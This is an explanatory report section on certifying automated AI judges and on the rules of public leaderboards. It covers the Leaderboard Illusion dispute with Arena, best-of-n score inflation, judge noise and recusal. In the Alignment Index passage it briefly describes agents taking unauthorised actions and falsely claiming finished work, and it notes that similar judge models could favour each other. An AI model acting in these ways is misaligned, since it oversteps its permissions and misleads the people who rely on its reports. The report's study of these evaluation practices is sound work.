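The best-known routes to independent verification of AI were designed for purposes other than auditing judges. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover how an organisation manages its AI, so an operator can hold one even if nobody has compared its judge with human experts. Under the EU AI Act, some high-risk systems need approval from an outside body, and the high-risk uses include marking students' work and sorting job applications. A judge that grades pupils' essays could therefore fall under the high-risk rules, but scoring chatbots for a leaderboard is not a listed use. Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers, but these would probably cover a judge only as part of the safety evaluations in which a developer used it.

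A certification scheme also needs a standard with requirements that a judge can pass or fail, which the 2026 guidance doesn't provide. NIST's *Outline* describes something closer, a proposed standard for testing and evaluating AI, which NIST intends to give to the international committee that writes AI standards. The *Outline* is still an early document, and a general testing standard would need a supplement for judges.

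A buyer told that a judge is "certified" should ask for the certificate's scope. If the scope covers a management system, a company or a model, rather than a judge configuration and a task, the certificate provides little information about the scores. The buyer can also look up the laboratory on the accreditation body's public list and check that its accreditation covers testing automated judges.

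### For and against certification

Certification would avoid duplicated work. Hundreds of hospitals might use the same chatbot ranking, and few have a statistician who can interpret a kappa of 0.74. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials issued by outside bodies, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to consider readers without technical training. An insurer could use a certificate with a fixed meaning much more easily than ten audit reports that each measure something different.

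Certification would also give testers a stronger incentive to avoid mistakes. A laboratory that makes too many can lose its accreditation and much of its business, whereas an academic who makes one publishes a correction. The Princeton researchers add that an aviation system has to meet a reliability target before it enters service, and that the target depends on how serious a failure would be. Schemes for judges could work the same way, requiring higher reliability for scoring medical advice than for scoring travel tips.

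The most practical objection to certifying judges is that they change quickly. Certifying a product often takes months, and a judge's maker may update or retire the model in that time. If every replacement needed a new certificate, operators would be tempted to keep an outdated judge to avoid the paperwork. A hosted judge can also change without any announcement, and its certificate would then describe a version that no longer exists. Short expiry dates and monthly checks on anchor items reduce this risk but raise the cost.

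**False assurance** from a certificate may do more harm than having no certificate. Readers tend to notice a certificate but forget what it covers, so one for grading English replies could end up in an advert for a chatbot that answers in Spanish. A scheme that tested only repeatability could also certify a useless judge, since it would give a top score to Dussert's example of a judge that marks every reply as compliant.

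**Cost** would fall hardest on small operators. Labelling 700 replies at $15 each costs $10,500, getting a second opinion on a quarter of them costs about $2,600, and the auditor's fee in the earlier budget was $20,000. Each certificate would therefore cost about $33,000, or $66,000 a year if certificates last six months, before the certifier's own charges. A company with large customers could afford this for one important test. A university group with a free benchmark probably couldn't, and if buyers came to expect certificates, some of the most independent operators would disappear. Sharing sets of expert labels would lower the cost, but only for operators with similar enough tasks.

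Teaching to the test is a risk wherever a pass mark exists. In August 2026, NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which describes a flexible approach to evaluation. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) warns companies against turning it into a checklist. Marks cites Goodhart's Law, that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. A judge's maker could train the model on a public certification test, and an operator could adjust the judge's prompt until it barely passed.

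Even without tuning, an operator could keep retrying until it passed by luck. Suppose the limit is again 75%, the laboratory uses 140 new unacceptable replies each time, and the judge's true rejection rate is 72%. Under the simple rule, the judge has about a one in four chance of passing each attempt and about three in four of passing at least once in five. The strict rule cuts the chance over five attempts to about 2%. The laboratory should also keep its test replies secret, replace them regularly and print the number of attempts on the certificate.

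The objections about change and cost are much weaker if the scheme accredits whoever tests the judges instead of certifying each judge. An outside laboratory, or a large operator's testing team, would prove to an accreditation body that it can collect labels properly, measure bias and recognise when a judge has changed. It could then test a new judge in days, using methods the body had already approved. Accreditation bodies already allow something similar, called a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory add or modify tests of a kind it has shown it can do. Even an accredited in-house team would have an interest in the result, so an outside laboratory would be the better choice for scores that patients or large contracts depend on.

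Accreditation would still need assessors who understand automated judges, and there are few of them. It would also need a way to compare laboratories' results. A simple method would be to send several laboratories the same judge configuration and unlabelled answers, have each recruit its own experts, and see whether they measure similar error rates for the judge. If one laboratory found that the judge rejected 80% of bad answers and another found 60%, neither would be ready to issue certificates.

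## Setting the rules of a public leaderboard

A leaderboard can mislead readers even when its judge is accurate, because the operator's rules can also change the ranking. The operator decides which models may enter, how many private attempts each developer gets and which scores become public.

The best-documented dispute over leaderboard rules is about Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Its main ranking uses human votes, not an automated judge. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or a tie. Arena then ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Rules about entry and publication have much the same effect when an AI judge casts the votes, so operators of judge-scored leaderboards can learn from the dispute.

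### The case against Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the data came from Arena's public releases, and the researchers collected another 5,800 contests themselves. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than rival closed models did.

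Their most serious finding was that developers could privately test unreleased models under code names, see the scores and publish only the model they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

Developers also received very different amounts of data. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all contests, while the highest share for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%. A developer that served its own model saw every prompt sent to it, but one whose model ran on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models,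 although it officially listed only 47 models as retired.

The researchers tested the value of Arena data by training a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks.

### How picking the best score raises a rank

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,300, and each copy gets 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength. The standard error of each win rate is 0.5/√1,000, or 1.6 percentage points. In an even match, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so each rating has a standard error of about 11 points.

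The highest of ten such ratings is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true rating. The developer can therefore expect to publish a score of about 1,317. If three rivals have well-established ratings of 1,305, 1,310 and 1,315, the model moves from fourth place to first without improving.

In practice the variants differ, so choosing the best score also tends to find a better model. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of *σ* and each measurement has a standard error of *e*, the expected gain from picking the top score is

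*m* × √(*σ*² + *e*²),

where *m* is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. A share *σ*² / (*σ*² + *e*²) of this gain is real, and the rest is luck. The table shows the gain in Elo points when *e* is 11 and *σ* is either zero or 15.

| Variants tested | Identical variants: luck | Different variants: real gain | Different variants: luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
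| 10 | 17 | 19 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 24 | 13 |

New votes reduce the error from luck. If the winning copy in the first example gets 2,000 votes after its release and Arena pools them with the original 1,000, the expected error falls from 17 points to about 6. If Arena discards the early votes, the expected error falls to zero. The real gain remains, but it is a gain in pleasing Arena's voters and may not help anyone else.

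Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

### Arena's reply

Arena rejected most of the paper's conclusions, and it was right on some points.

**The size of the advantage.** Singh and colleagues reported that testing ten variants could add about 100 points to a developer's best score. Arena replied that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. The formula above explains most of the disagreement. With 3,000 votes for each variant, the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 14 points, or slightly less if some votes were ties. Arena's figure is therefore plausible if luck is the only cause. A gain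 of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, which seems high for versions of one model. Singh and colleagues also give a figure of about 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a much smaller spread. The advantage depends on how much the variants differed, and only Arena and the developers have the variants' scores.

Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so their scores differ by no more than chance would explain. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that publishes the higher score still benefits from the chance difference.

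**Equal access.** According to Arena, any developer could test as many variants as its system had room for, and large companies tested more because they built more. Arena had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. Since January 2025, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including vision models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests the old policy hadn't made this clear.

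Arena objected to a claim that open-source models accounted for only 8.8% of contests, saying that the share of open models was 40.9%. The two sides were mostly counting different things. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and models with only open weights at 29.7%, a combined 38.6%, which is close to Arena's 40.9%.

**Training on Arena data.** Training on similar prompts more than doubled the win rate on Arena-Hard, which has 500 fixed questions and an automated judge. Arena fairly objected that this proves nothing about human voters. But the use of an automated judge makes the result more worrying for operators of judge-scored tests.

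Arena also explained that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. This is sensible for a popular website, but it gives the leading developers more data.

### What Arena changed

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out its current rules. The table compares them with the five changes that Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
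|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Private results go only to the developer, which may withdraw an unreleased model during the test |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire closed, open-weight and open-source models in equal proportions | No such requirement |
| Choose contests that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
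| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena has therefore clearly adopted only the last recommendation, but it has also made changes of its own. It first promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The label that Arena introduced in September 2025, "preliminary", covers every model that it tested anonymously before release. This rule is broader but vaguer, because the label stays until there are "enough" new votes.

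Arena also changed its rules after a dispute over Llama 4. Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters, and Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer that wants a score at launch, before a model is generally available, must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be tested again.

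Discarding early votes would be simpler than labelling scores. Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

Arena also publishes its ranking software and part of its data, and it concludes that anyone can audit the leaderboard. An outsider can check the calculation on the published votes, but those votes don't show how many private variants a developer tested or what those variants scored.

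### Who pays for Arena

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It is now a company and, according to Lightspeed's *Arena*, is led by three co-founders: chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief technology officer Wei-Lin Chiang and chairman Ion Stoica.

Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) reports that Felicis and UC Investments led the January round, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Readers would benefit from knowing which of these investors also own shares in the companies Arena ranks.

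The public leaderboard is free to use, and Arena's revenue comes from paid evaluations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this revenue reached $100 million a year in June. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena sells AI developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of a model's performance, based on users' feedback. In its October announcement, Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on this role.

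Arena has no model of its own in the ranking, but some of its customers are developers whose models it ranks, and it could lose a contract over a bad score. This conflict is a reason to have someone else check the private tests, the part of the ranking that outsiders can't see, though it doesn't show that Arena has favoured anyone.

### When a neat ranking hides noisy verdicts

Another problem with judge-scored leaderboards is that the judge may not apply the criteria the operator publishes. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* examined this on Arena-Hard Auto, an automated version of the 500-question test. Four judges compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model. They scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

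To measure how closely the verdicts followed the five scores (schematic adherence), the researchers fitted the equation

*o* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*f*₁ + … + *b*₅*f*₅ + error,

where *o* is the overall verdict and each *f* is the score on one criterion. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever explained more of the variation in the verdicts. The table shows how much remained unexplained.

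| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ 32B | 52% with reasoning, 60% to 61% without |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 71% with reasoning, 87% to 91% without |

The other measure, psychometric validity, combines one statistic for consistency with two for how distinct the criteria are. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. A judge that scores style and correctness almost identically isn't measuring them separately, even if the rubric lists both.

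These results justify checking a rubric, but unexplained variation isn't all noise. The prompt instructed the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question. A judge that gave safety more weight in medical questions than in poetry would be following its instructions, but an equation with the same weights for every question would fit its verdicts badly. Strong models also tend to write answers that are more correct and more complete, so some overlap between criteria is real. The study covered one benchmark, and all four judges are now old.

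The researchers also argue that converting verdicts to Elo ratings hides the uncertainty. After the conversion, the five criteria explained nearly 100% of the differences. This is partly because each rating averages over hundreds of verdicts, so their random errors mostly cancel out.

Elo ratings also rank models in a single order, whatever the results. Suppose model A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 55%. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives A about 1,012 points, B 1,000 and C 988. A reader would conclude that A is better than C, although C wins 55% of their comparisons. An operator can avoid this by publishing the win rate for each pair beside the ratings.

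### How judge-scored leaderboards handle these problems

Arena itself uses automated judges for some of its newer rankings. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks AI agents by how they behave in real sessions. Since October, one of its scores has depended on a judge that looks for failed commands. The table compares this score with Arena-Hard Auto and the tests that Artificial Analysis runs.

| | Artificial Analysis | Agent Arena's command score | Arena-Hard Auto |
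|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of judge | Selected GPT-5.6 Luna for its agreement with human judgement | A language model that the changelog doesn't name | GPT-4 for the stored verdicts on 72 models |
| Related models | Three companies' judges and hidden names on GDPval-AA, but a single OpenAI judge on several other tests | No recusal rule in the changelog | GPT-4 judged every model |
| Change of judge | Reported how far scores moved in August 2026 | Explained the change and promised recalculated scores | Stored verdicts let others recalculate the old ranking |

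None of these arrangements keeps a judge away from its own company's models.

Appeals seem to be the least developed part of the rules. Arena invites feedback by email or on GitHub, but its policy doesn't cover who would decide a disputed score or how quickly. A developer can at least inspect Arena-Hard Auto's stored verdicts and publish objections.

Two other Arena projects will make such rules more important. One ranking combines human votes with factual accuracy labels, which have a default weight of 25%. Arena has labelled more than two million factual claims for it, far more than people could easily check by hand. The Alignment Index, which Arena released in October 2026, measures how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute information to the wrong source or claim to have finished work that they haven't. In the first results, OpenAI models took several of the top places and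 Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. Arena doesn't explain in its changelog who or what decides that an action was unauthorised. If an automated judge decides, every question about favouritism in this report would apply to that ranking.

In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues at Cornell University have models judge one another on qualities such as kindness, then average the verdicts, giving more weight to models that the others rate highly. The weights and scores depend on each other, so the researchers solve for both at once. This means a leaderboard's operator doesn't have to choose a single judge, but every judge is also being scored. If one company enters six similar models that prefer each other's style, they may raise both their own scores and their weight as judges.

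### NIST's hidden tests

A government can run a test without selling anything to the companies it evaluates. NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST supplies the data, measures and scoring. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the test data stays in a sealed-off environment so that developers can't train on it beforehand.

The programme is still small. Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, reports that it will have four phases. It starts with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST will accept very few additional tests and models in the first phase. NIST eventually wants hundreds of fully automated tests, covering university, company and open-source models.

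Hidden data would protect a judge-scored test just as well, but it wouldn't make the judge accurate. Tasks such as analysing an image often have a definite answer, so AITE's first phase may show little about how a government would choose or audit a judge for open-ended answers.

A bigger weakness is that a developer that expects a poor result can stay away, leaving buyers with no score. The leaderboard in NIST's earlier GenAI programme showed results without participants' names. Anonymity probably encourages companies to take part, but a hospital can't choose a chatbot from an anonymous list.

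### Who should operate a leaderboard

| Operator | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Arena | Money and staff to add models quickly | Ranked developers may be its customers |
| University | Chatbot Arena in its early days | No need to sell evaluations | Unstable funding and few permanent staff |
| Industry consortium | MLCommons | Rivals share the cost and watch one another | Members may all prefer lenient tests |
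| Government | NIST's AITE | No commercial clients, and data that it can keep secret | Slow growth and voluntary participation |

The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in Arena, argued for a commercial operator when it announced its investment in Vals, another AI evaluation company. a16z says every market eventually needs an independent scorekeeper, and compares this role to that of the debt-rating agencies Moody's and S&P. The comparison also shows the danger, because companies that issue debt pay those agencies for their ratings, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

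A company is still the most practical operator for a leaderboard that has to keep up with new models. Arena added models on most days of September 2026, which would be hard for a university group or a government agency. A university has weaker commercial incentives, but a project's success can change that, as it did with Chatbot Arena. UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, was one of Arena's lead investors in January, so the university now has a financial interest in the company that grew out of its research.

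A consortium suits tests that change slowly and need agreement on what counts as a failure. It should give users and smaller developers some of the votes, because the largest companies could otherwise write rules to suit themselves. Governments are best placed to run tests that contain dangerous questions or support regulation. If the law required companies to take part, few scores would be missing.

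### A draft set of rules

An operator of any kind could adopt the following rules:

1. **Private tests.** A developer may test up to three unreleased variants before each launch. The operator publishes the number tested, and the public score uses only questions or votes that played no part in those tests.
2. **Recusal.** No judge scores a comparison that includes a model from its own company, or one that the developer says it trained on the judge's outputs.
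3. **Margins of error.** Each score has a margin that covers both the choice of questions and the judge's mistakes. Models that the results can't separate share a rank.
4. **Change log.** The operator announces every change to the judge, the scoring formula or the list of models, with old and new scores for the same answers.
5. **Appeals.** Anyone may challenge a score within 60 days. Experts regrade a random sample without knowing which model wrote each answer, and the operator publishes the result.
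6. **Outside audit.** An auditor whom the operator didn't choose examines the leaderboard every year, including the records of private tests, and publishes the report whatever it finds.

The limit on private tests matters more when an AI judge gives the verdicts. Arena can correct a lucky score with new votes on new prompts, but an automated test usually has a fixed set of questions, so rerunning it repeats much of the same luck. The operator therefore needs to set aside separate questions for the final score, which makes that score less precise. If it splits 1,000 questions in half, the margin of error on a 50% win rate rises from 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points. Writing another 1,000 questions would avoid this but cost more.

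Singh and colleagues want operators to publish every private score as well. This would be the most transparent option, but developers might stop testing early versions in public, and buyers have little use for the score of a model they can't buy. Publishing the number of variants lets readers estimate how much luck could have helped. A limit on variants can't stop a developer from practising privately against a similar judge, so it doesn't replace secret questions and prompts.

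**Recusal** protects against a judge that underrates its own family of models as well as one that favours it, and there is evidence of both. For a pairwise test, recusal requires judges from at least three companies. Models from Anthropic and Meta are competing for first place on GDPval-AA, so the OpenAI and Google judges could decide between them. A contest between OpenAI and Google models would leave only the Anthropic judge. The main drawback is that the most accurate judge for a task may have to sit out important comparisons. Recusal also depends on developers making honest declarations about training data.

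An operator that doesn't want to lose those verdicts can estimate the favouritism and remove it. Arena did something similar with human votes in May 2026. In one type of contest, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if their company had also produced the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model. For a judge, the equation would be

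log odds that *i* beats *j* = *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ + *cx*,

where *b* is the logarithm of a model's strength, *x* is 1 if the judge is related only to *i*, −1 if it is related only to *j*, and 0 otherwise. The fitted value of *c* measures the favouritism, and 0.1 would be worth about 17 Elo points. The operator should estimate *c* separately for each judge. It also needs verdicts from unrelated judges on comparable answers, to separate favouritism from merit.

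Publishing **margins of error** costs little if the operator has already labelled enough answers, but it makes the ranking less exciting. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GDPval-AA by nine points, but the margin of error on that lead is about 37 points if the top two models' errors are independent, so both should share first place. To separate models nine points apart, the operator would need about 5,700 independent comparisons between them. At one cent each, the verdicts would cost $57. But GDPval-AA has 220 tasks, and repeating them doesn't provide independent evidence, so most of the money would go on new tasks.

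Arena's change log is a good model for other operators because it often gives reasons. In September 2026, for example, Arena changed its score for how well agents respond to correction. The old score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. The new score counts every turn that Arena can judge. The change is sensible, but it probably helps the newest leading models, which Arena noted need fewer corrections. Some of those models' developers may be paying Arena customers. Publishing both sets of scores would let readers see which models gained. Rescoring stored answers is cheap, so the main cost is staff time.

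An **appeal** can make a score less accurate if the developer chooses which verdicts to challenge. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, the judge's wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancelled out, giving a score of 69% instead of 70%. If the developer successfully appealed all 70 wrong failures and nobody reviewed the passes, the score would rise to 76%, six points too high. The experts should therefore regrade a random sample of all the answers. If they find a general fault in the judge, the operator should correct every model's score, not just the one under appeal. Regrading 100 answers at $15 each costs $1,500. A refundable deposit would discourage frivolous appeals, and the operator could waive it for academics and small developers.

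The outside audit is the most expensive rule for a small operator. An audit like the one in the earlier budget costs about $24,000. Arena could pay for one ten times as large with about 0.24% of its annual revenue, but $24,000 might be more than a university group spends on running its whole benchmark. Such a group could instead publish all its answers and verdicts for other researchers to check, provided it doesn't run private tests.

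*The Leaderboard Illusion* shows how much outsiders can discover and where their lack of access limits them. Cohere's researchers had a commercial reason to look for unfair treatment, which helped them find private testing that most users didn't know about. But they never saw the private variants' scores, so they had to simulate the advantage this testing gave, and whether it was 11 points or 100 is still disputed. An auditor with Arena's records could compare each chosen variant's scores before and after release to measure directly how much of the earlier score was luck.
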